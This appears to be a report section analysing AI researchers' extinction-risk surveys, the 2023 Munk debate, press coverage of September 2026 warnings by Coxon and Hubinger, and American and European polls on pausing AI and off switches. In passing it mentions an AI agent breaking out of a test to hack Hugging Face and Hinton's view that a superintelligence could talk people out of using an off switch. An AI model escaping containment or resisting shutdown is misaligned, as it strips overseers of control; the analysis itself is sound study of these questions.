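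Asking people to assume that a machine exists can be a reasonable way to find out what they think it would do. Their answer is then only the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, which is the second factor in the product from the first section. A journalist who quotes it as the total risk would be exaggerating. The three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, so a respondent who thinks such a machine is impossible can answer zero.

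In the *FAQ*, Grace answered several of Dietterich's complaints without naming him. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50, so people didn't need to care about AI risk to take part. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before they read anything about extinction. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so it's unlikely that many sceptics quit in disgust. Differently worded questions produced similar results.

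These are good answers to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, but they can't rule it out. In the 2024 survey, the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more were about 760 people, or just under 4% of everyone invited. Some of those who didn't answer would surely have put it that high too, but the claim that half of AI researchers see a risk this large depends on those who responded resembling those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists another possible bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such optimism could also raise the risk estimates, since people who expect powerful AI sooner may see more danger in it.

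The answers are weaker on Dietterich's main point. All the wordings mention extinction, so similar results across them show little about the effect of mentioning it. The results also differed somewhat. In 2023 the median was 10% for the version about "human inability to control" AI causing extinction or severe loss of power, and 5% for the broader version about AI advances causing either outcome in any way. The broader event includes the narrower one, so it can't be less likely. Different people answered the two versions, but random groups of this size should not differ so much unless the words about control made the danger easier to imagine.

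The format of the answer may matter even more. In another study, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace points out that this result has been found only once, and that people who mean practically zero could write 0% or 1% instead of 5%. Her argument is reasonable for the median, but the experiment is a reason to be cautious about treating 5% as a measurement. Grace herself calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, but she thinks they are still useful because they refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

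Researchers seldom put extinction first when they can name any concern. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about a problem that already exists.

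### The Munk Debate

Four prominent scientists debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against them.

Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines could become more capable than people fairly soon, and that nobody knew how to control them. Someone could deliberately give a machine a harmful goal, or the machine could acquire one by accident. Bengio and Tegmark didn't need to show that extinction was likely, since even a small chance of it would be a threat.

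LeCun's case was largely about engineering. He thought language models were too limited to become dangerous in this way and would be replaced by a different design, with objectives and safeguards built in from the start. Engineers would improve these gradually, as they had done with jet engines to make them reliable. He also saw no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. This is close to position 3, that ordinary engineering will suffice, and it is as much a claim that catastrophe can be prevented as that it is unlikely. The comparison with jet engines works only if early failures are survivable, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. And if instrumental convergence is right, a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate.

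Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity yet too stupid to understand what people meant by an instruction. This objection is strong against a machine that misunderstands its orders, but weaker against the kind Soares fears, which understands what people want and pursues something else. Mitchell also considered extinction speculative and thought that talk of it distracted from real harms, such as bias and disinformation.

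Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Afterwards 64% did, a small net gain for LeCun and Mitchell. At Harvard, where Soares faced questions but no opponent, the audience's estimates of the risk rose. The audiences and questions were too different for a proper comparison, but a warning is plausibly less persuasive when someone competent argues against it. The vote also didn't separate opinions about the danger from opinions about preventing it. A listener who thought AI could be deadly but trusted LeCun's engineers to prevent a catastrophe might have voted either way.

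In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. He said in January 2026 that this work had made him much more optimistic. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in October 2025, which Bengio signed, calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds the kind of AI he had described in Toronto. He did so because he still doesn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. Mitchell continues to question whether high test scores show that AI understands anything as people do.

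### Likelihood and prevention

Most of these researchers asked how likely a catastrophe is, and few asked whether people could avert it. AI Impacts came closer to the second question by asking about the pace of progress. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% preferred the current pace, and 34% wanted it slower. The share who wanted it much slower had risen from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have changed after the incidents of 2026, but a different sample or question could also explain the increase.

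Even a clear preference for slowing AI development doesn't show whether a researcher thinks catastrophe can be averted. One researcher might want a slower pace because it would make catastrophe avoidable, and another because it would give everyone a few more years before it came. Field asked respondents when they wanted AGI, and 42% answered "eventually, but not soon" while 7% said never. Field didn't ask whether they thought anyone could enforce either answer.

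In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, assuming business as usual. For 18 of the risks, they saw a more than 10% chance of what the study calls a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Such outcomes would be terrible, but less severe than extinction. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and to governments and other regulators. This suggests they thought these groups could help, though people also assign responsibility to those who are unlikely to live up to it.

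Interviews can bring out reasons and disagreements that a survey collecting only probabilities would miss. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about the possibility that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Twenty of them named this among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem.

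A probability estimate can also include an unstated judgment about prevention. One of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought it more likely that countries would coordinate and slow AI research.

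## How the news reported the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, newspapers around the world reported that Evan Hubinger, an AI researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Like the survey figures, the number by itself didn't show whether he thought people could still prevent the catastrophe, so readers had to rely on the rest of the article to find out.

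### From a resignation to a presidential post

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from employees of AI companies with 1,171 signatures, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". He wrote that his company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human help.

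Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An Associated Press story, published in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

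The rest of the thread was less hopeless. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon as "optimistic about the potential for coordination". He thought incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face could make American companies more willing to agree to a slower pace, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This is close to position 4, that only a large effort and a slower pace will avert catastrophe. He also asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is a fatalistic reason for carrying on.

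According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, which would leave people little more than a year to act.

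Hubinger replied on Wednesday, 9 September. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He later said the risk from current models was low.

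Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday, 12 September. He warned that within six to twelve months an AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* also quotes his argument that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and they used that time for alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

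Three other executives endorsed the essay the same day, and Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes them all. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. None of the three said in his reply how much anyone would slow down.

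*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) counts Trump's post of Monday, 14 September, as his third rejection of AI safety regulation in three days. In the same post he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The second claim concerns prevention, and comes closest to position 3, that ordinary engineering and regulation will suffice. But CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* notes that it wasn't clear which powers he meant.

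CBS News also quotes Vice President Vance, who was milder. He acknowledged to reporters the same day that there were "obviously risks to AI" but found it a little weird that so many AI companies were begging for regulation. His remark is more a reason to scrutinize the companies' proposals than a denial of the danger. It doesn't answer Coxon's complaint that a company under pressure to race will cut corners.

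### Six accounts of the same warning

The table compares six English-language articles about Coxon and Hubinger. This small comparison can't show how common any of their reporting choices were. Besides the articles in Fortune, Khaleej Times and CBS News, it includes *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), a story from the French news agency AFP published in The Straits Times of Singapore. The other two are *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, from the Indian business newspaper Mint, and *‘Gambling with our lives’*, from The Indian Express, a general daily.

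| Outlet | What the headline chose | Hubinger's estimate | Remedies mentioned | Critics of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | "More than 10%", without the decade | Given with the decade | The July statement and the House kill switch bill | None |
| Fortune (AP) | The gamble and Coxon's alarm | Not given | Bernie Sanders's plan for a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Unnamed sceptics who suspect marketing |
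| The Straits Times (AFP) | The gamble, reworded | Given with the decade and the low current risk | A coordinated slowdown and regulation | None |
| Khaleej Times | The gamble | Not given | Pacing agreements and a temporary ban | None |
| Mint | "Could kill us all", and the shares Coxon gave up | Not given | Coordination and a temporary pause | None |
| The Indian Express | The gamble and Coxon's age | Not given | None | Anonymous users of X |

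No headline mentioned a remedy, but five of the six articles did, so people who saw only the headlines would not have learned that anyone had proposed one. Headlines have little room, and a researcher's resignation is more newsworthy than their support for coordination. Still, a headline that gave Coxon's age could perhaps also have said what he wanted.

Some reports also misstated the proposed remedies. CBS News wrote that the AI Kill Switch Act would let Congress switch off dangerous models, but the bill gives that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. AFP reported that the employees had called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, but they had asked for the tools that would make one possible. The Indian Express quoted an X user's complaint that Coxon had offered "zero solutions", although Coxon's thread contradicts this. AFP's headline has "playing" where Coxon wrote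 "gambling", perhaps because someone translated his words into French and back. The same story, published on 9 September, dates Pachocki's essay to 13 September.

None of the six articles quoted a scientist who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, though Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell have argued this for years. The AP cited unnamed sceptics, who objected that AI companies benefit when their products seem all-powerful. Mint partly answered this objection by reporting that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees must stay for six before they receive any shares, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation. That is good evidence about his own motive, but it doesn't show that he is right about the danger, or that nobody else at Anthropic benefits from such talk while the company prepares to sell shares to the public.

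### What happened to the number

Outside these six articles, editors changed Hubinger's estimate in several ways. McGreevy's (2026) Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both the number and the decade, but its browser title reads "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". The word "admits" makes a personal estimate sound like a fact that the company had been hiding.

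*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site SFist, rounded "more than 10%" down to 10%. The larger change is in the article's summary, which gives the risk as 10% "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post had no such condition, and his figure already took into account whatever safeguards he expects people to build. The added phrase made his estimate more reassuring, because a 10% risk without safeguards could go with a much smaller total risk.

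The worst example is a headline from a little-known site, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). It combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon, although the article's summary attributes them correctly. Neither man had given a 10% chance by 2030. If Hubinger's 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, would be about 4% (1 − 0.9^0.43). On that assumption, the headline roughly doubled his estimate, though Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly.

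Coxon wrote about what the people building AI believe. International Business Times kept that attribution in its headline, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presented the belief as his own prediction. The error is small because he does seem to share the belief, but his original claim was about many people and could be checked by asking them.

Two outlets framed the story in nearly fatalistic terms. *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), from the entertainment site Comic Sands, called the thread an "Alarming Rant", with the summary "Is it already too late?" The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* assumes that companies can do nothing, which neither Hubinger nor Coxon said. The article itself describes automated audits, safety tests and an overhaul of training environments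 at Anthropic, and asks whether such work can keep up with the models, which is close to Hubinger's worry.

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* shows that a popular article can include a warning's conditions in a few plain sentences. It first says that the danger depends on future systems becoming far more capable than today's and on researchers failing to solve the problem of controlling them. It then explains that the 10% figure is Hubinger's personal view, that Anthropic has adopted no such figure, and that he considers the present risk low.

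When the story moved to Washington, the quarrel between Trump and the executives dominated the coverage. In *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*, The New Republic wrote that both men insisted "everything is fine". That was unfair to Vance, who had acknowledged the risks before he questioned the companies' motives. Business Today printed Trump's plea not to "kill the Golden Goose" alongside Amodei's argument about an extra year or two, so its readers could at least compare a reason against slowing down with a reason for it.

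### Counting thousands of articles

Researchers who want to describe the press as a whole need a much larger sample. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a well-known early study of this kind in 2017. They took paragraphs about AI from thirty years of The New York Times, ending in 2016, and had crowd workers rate them for optimism, pessimism, and particular hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, although worries about losing control grew in the last years. The study covers only one newspaper, and its data end more than six years before ChatGPT.

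J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute read 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and about a third of the people quoted came from industry.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the tone. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. Their method sorted sentences by the kind of situation described, such as someone causing harm or giving a warning. Coverage increased tenfold, relied more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from early 2023 by theme and found impending danger among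 the most common.

These studies measure how much journalists wrote, whom they quoted and how worried they sounded. In most of them, an article that calls extinction likely would count as gloomy whether it describes a treaty as feasible or resistance as useless. Coders could distinguish the two kinds of article by recording whether each one names anything that would lower the risk, as the table above does for six articles.

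### Do extinction stories distract readers?

Mitchell complained at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this complaint in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Then they asked how concerned people were about various dangers.

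The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards, and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects. The experiments are strong evidence that catastrophic headlines do not distract individual readers from immediate harms.

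Experiments that question readers are weaker evidence about newsrooms and parliaments than about readers themselves. A reader can worry about present harms and extinction at once, but a front page has limited space and a committee has limited time. Readers' answers would not show whether editors in September dropped an investigation into biased software to make room for Coxon. To find out, researchers would have to count stories about present harms before and after a wave of extinction coverage.

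### Does it matter if the AI "thinks"?

Another criticism is that news reports describe AI in human terms. CBS News wrote that the model in the Hugging Face incident "went rogue" and hacked another company "on its own". Some researchers worry that such language leads people to overestimate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes people's views.

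The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about large language models or about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like YouTube. Each set came in two versions. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited excerpts from articles about severe dangers, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet.

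All participants answered questions before and after reading. Some questions were about losing control of AI, such as whether people may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. This is one of the few experiments to measure beliefs so closely related to whether a catastrophe can be prevented.

The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. A factor of 37 in favour of a change means the answers are 37 times as likely if reading shifted people's views as if it didn't. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then be about 97% sure (37 ÷ 38) that views had shifted.

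With both technologies combined, the results suggested that human-like wording had little or no effect on views about losing control. For language models alone, the subject of the September stories, the result was inconclusive. The wording also made no clear difference to most other opinions. Hou and colleagues warn that an effect could still build up over years of reading, which a single session can't show.

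Readers of the Doomsday packet became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). The evidence on whether their views about losing control of AI changed was inconclusive.

The loss of confidence in testing suggests that frightening articles could weaken faith in a remedy as well as raise worry, but the study's design makes this uncertain. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to draw more sceptical answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The same problem could have hidden or exaggerated a change in views about control. It matters less for the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

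An article's omissions may therefore matter more than its verbs. The phrase "on its own" in the CBS News report describes the AI in human terms, but it also leaves out that OpenAI had told the agents to hack. A reader who doesn't know that will misjudge how the incident happened and how engineers might prevent the next one, even if an editor replaces "went rogue" with "malfunctioned".

### Two complaints about the press

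People who think the danger is exaggerated accuse journalists of amplifying doom. The September headlines give them some support, especially the invented figure of 10% by 2030, and so does the absence of any named sceptical scientist from the six articles. The studies of 2023 coverage also found that it often discussed danger. But the warning came from a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who had published his estimate under his own name, and it would have been odd for reporters to ignore it. The complaint is fairer about what journalists left out, such as the time span, the low risk from current models, or the proposed slowdown.

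People who think the danger is real complain that the press treated it as science fiction for too long. They cite Terminator pictures and decades of mostly optimistic coverage in The New York Times. Journalists could have found worried experts by asking, since the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 already gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the journalists' defence, no AI agent had yet broken out of a test and into another company's computers, and editors had more reason to lead with things that had happened.

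Some of the blame may belong to the people journalists interviewed. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Amodei told CBS News that the industry had for too long "lied to people about the fact that this technology had risks". Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, and Amodei may have had his competitors in mind. If both are right, though, the heavy use of industry sources that the Reuters Institute found in 2018 would have made the coverage calmer than those sources were in private.

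## What the polls of 2025 and 2026 measured

Several pollsters questioned Americans about AI within weeks of the September 2026 warnings. They mostly asked how dangerous AI is or how fast companies should develop it. None of the main questions was about whether people could still avert a catastrophe, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what Americans think about that.

### How worried people said they were

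Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In another question, 48% said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22% didn't know.

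Other polls worded the question differently. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll for the magazine The Argument, taken before the September warnings, in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. It also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

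Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC (the Associated Press and the research centre NORC) asked mainly about the pace and safety of AI development. Their results appeared in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nine months earlier, Balara (2025) reported a similar Fox News poll in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

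| Poll | Date | Sample | Question, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Published 18 December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
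| Politico/Public First | Same | Same | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
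| AP-NORC | Before the November 2026 midterms | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The share of Americans who seem afraid of AI in this table runs from 17% to 73%, depending on how strong a statement they had to accept. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as many AI researchers do, can be very concerned about it without thinking it likely. "Moderate risk" is even vaguer, because one person may use it for a 2% chance and another for 30%. The 63% therefore can't be turned into a public p(doom). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", though strictly speaking, people who called the risk very low also think it could.

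These questions mention only destruction, extinction or survival, so they leave out an ending like that of *Colossus*, in which people live on but no longer control their future.

The September headlines may not explain the 63%, because Americans gave similar answers three years earlier. Reason reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 in which 61% of 4,415 adults said AI could threaten the future of civilisation. The questions differ, so the two figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same. Reuters/Ipsos asked one question repeatedly in 2026, and the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That rise could easily be chance in samples of this size, even though 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

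Some of the gloom about AI may reflect a broader pessimism. In October 2025, 59% of the 1,770 adults questioned by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) said the country was on the wrong track. People in that mood may also give gloomy answers about a technology they rarely think about.

### The same questions in six countries

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax (2026), between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The figure for the United States was 17%, which implies an average of about 11% for the other five countries ((6 × 12 − 17) ÷ 5). Americans were therefore more likely to think destruction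 almost certain, although worry overall was not more common among them.

Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain. Only Britain was above 50%, and by less than the margin of error of 2.2 points. In every country, more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. The Romanian news channel Digi24 reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, although the figures it gave were about half.

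Public First also asked about the usual objection to slowing AI development in one country, which is that other countries would race ahead. In Canada and Britain, 53% preferred to fall behind in AI if that meant putting safety first. In the United States, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said the country must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. The Canadian and British answers show that many people would accept the disadvantages of slowing down alone, but not that they think it would work.

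Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, told Politico that the poll fitted the classic pattern of a technology panic, with few bad effects today and much fear of the future. He noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and he expected people's experience with AI to catch up with their fear of it.

An earlier American survey partly supports him. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes 2,000 interviews carried out for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Daily AI users were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, with 39% in favor. But among people who scored high on a test of their knowledge of current AI abilities, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared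 with 48% of low scorers. This suggests that fear of AI does not come mainly from ignorance.

### How the choices on offer move the answers

Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival. When asked which danger worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. At least 25% (73 + 52 − 100) were therefore both concerned about survival and more worried about human misuse. The remedies for the two dangers differ. An operator with an off switch could stop an agent that was out of control, but the switch would not help if the operator were the attacker.

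The CBS News and Quinnipiac results are compatible, because the polls asked different questions. CBS News found that most people worry about AI acting on its own. Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents put that worry first, but the others may well have had it too.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of three questions, put to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, that each offered a choice between two policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. A ban on building systems more powerful than today's also beat no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but lost to standards by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of the voters (63 − 21) must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Someone who likes standards best and no regulation least would give both answers without changing their mind.

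The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. That is fair, but the wording also favored the standards option. The question described guardrails that would prevent AI from "evading human control", so voters could choose them without judging whether engineers know how to build them. Even Yudkowsky would presumably prefer working guardrails to a ban.

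The other option, which the institute called a ban, was a pause that would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe. Other pollsters have described pauses and bans differently. In 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after telling respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 whether they agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

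| Pollster | What respondents could support | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | A six-month pause that technology leaders had called for | Oppose | 69% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Disagree | 69% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Oppose | Just under two-thirds |
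| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is good enough | Continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Three other options on pace | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban until research proves it safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |

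Either side of the debate could cite a figure from the last column. Support for a halt is highest where respondents could only approve or disapprove of one, and lowest where they could choose something milder. Wording doesn't explain all the differences, because the polls come from different years and samples, but the two AI Policy Institute rows come from the same people on the same days. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow down and another 30% wanted to stop, so 77% wanted AI companies to go slower than they do now, far more than the 48% who wanted Politico's pause. The Politico poll had no suitable answer for people who wanted slower progress but no halt, which may be one reason why 22% of its respondents didn't know.

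A middle answer changes other results in the same way. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, while 52% think it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives and reported no such middle group. In that poll, 53% expected more harm than good.

Earlier polls had the same problem. A Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE in November 2022 estimated that 82% of Americans would support government regulation of AI. Regulation in general is easier to support than another federal agency. When Monmouth University asked two months later about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, only 55% were in favour and 41% were against.

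Polls differ on which age group is more worried. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll on the speed of AI development, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Gallup found the sharpest recent rise in negative views among adults under 30. This may be because young people are both more excited about AI and more worried about its speed, but the samples also differ, so one poll is not enough to support a headline about the fears of the young or the old.

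### The off switch that 86% want

The AI Policy Institute's June poll also included the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Eighty-six per cent agreed, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, while 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. The poll took place before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and before the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House, so neither event can explain the result.

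Both the institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign on AI, so their questions are worth reading closely. They have published the full wording. The off-switch statement has two weaknesses. People tend to agree with statements put to them, especially if they have no firm opinion. The statement also follows two others in the questionnaire, one about a "serious risk of losing control" of AI and one about building AI smarter than humans, so respondents had just been reminded of the danger twice.

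The Future of Life Institute's poll of February 2026 gives some idea of how much the question format matters, because the same people answered in two formats. When they rated the statement that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms for prompt shutdown, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. When they chose between two short paragraphs, 77% chose the one in favour of human control and a dependable off switch, and 11% chose the one with the argument that hard rules on control slow progress. The difference of only six points in support suggests that the wish for a switch is more than a habit of agreeing with statements. But the comparison isn't clean, because the paragraphs covered several topics at once. The opposing paragraph also left out the strongest argument against relying on a switch, which is that it might not work.

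A better test would give half the respondents the reverse statement, that companies don't need to guarantee an off switch. Suppose 10% of people agree with whatever they read. They would agree with either statement, so they would be among the 86% who supported an off switch. Subtracting them would leave 76% with a real preference, still a large majority.

People could agree with the institute's statement that there should be a guaranteed off switch whether or not they believe one is possible. Someone who thinks people can always turn off a computer could agree. Geoffrey Hinton expects a superintelligence to talk people out of using the switch, but he could reasonably want a guaranteed one while doubting that anyone can provide it. A fatalist could agree for the same reason.

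The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that its question named no mechanism. It describes three kinds that researchers discuss: control over specialised chips, restrictions on the model itself, and access to a data centre's power and network. These differ greatly in difficulty, and a respondent may have pictured any of them, or just a single off switch.

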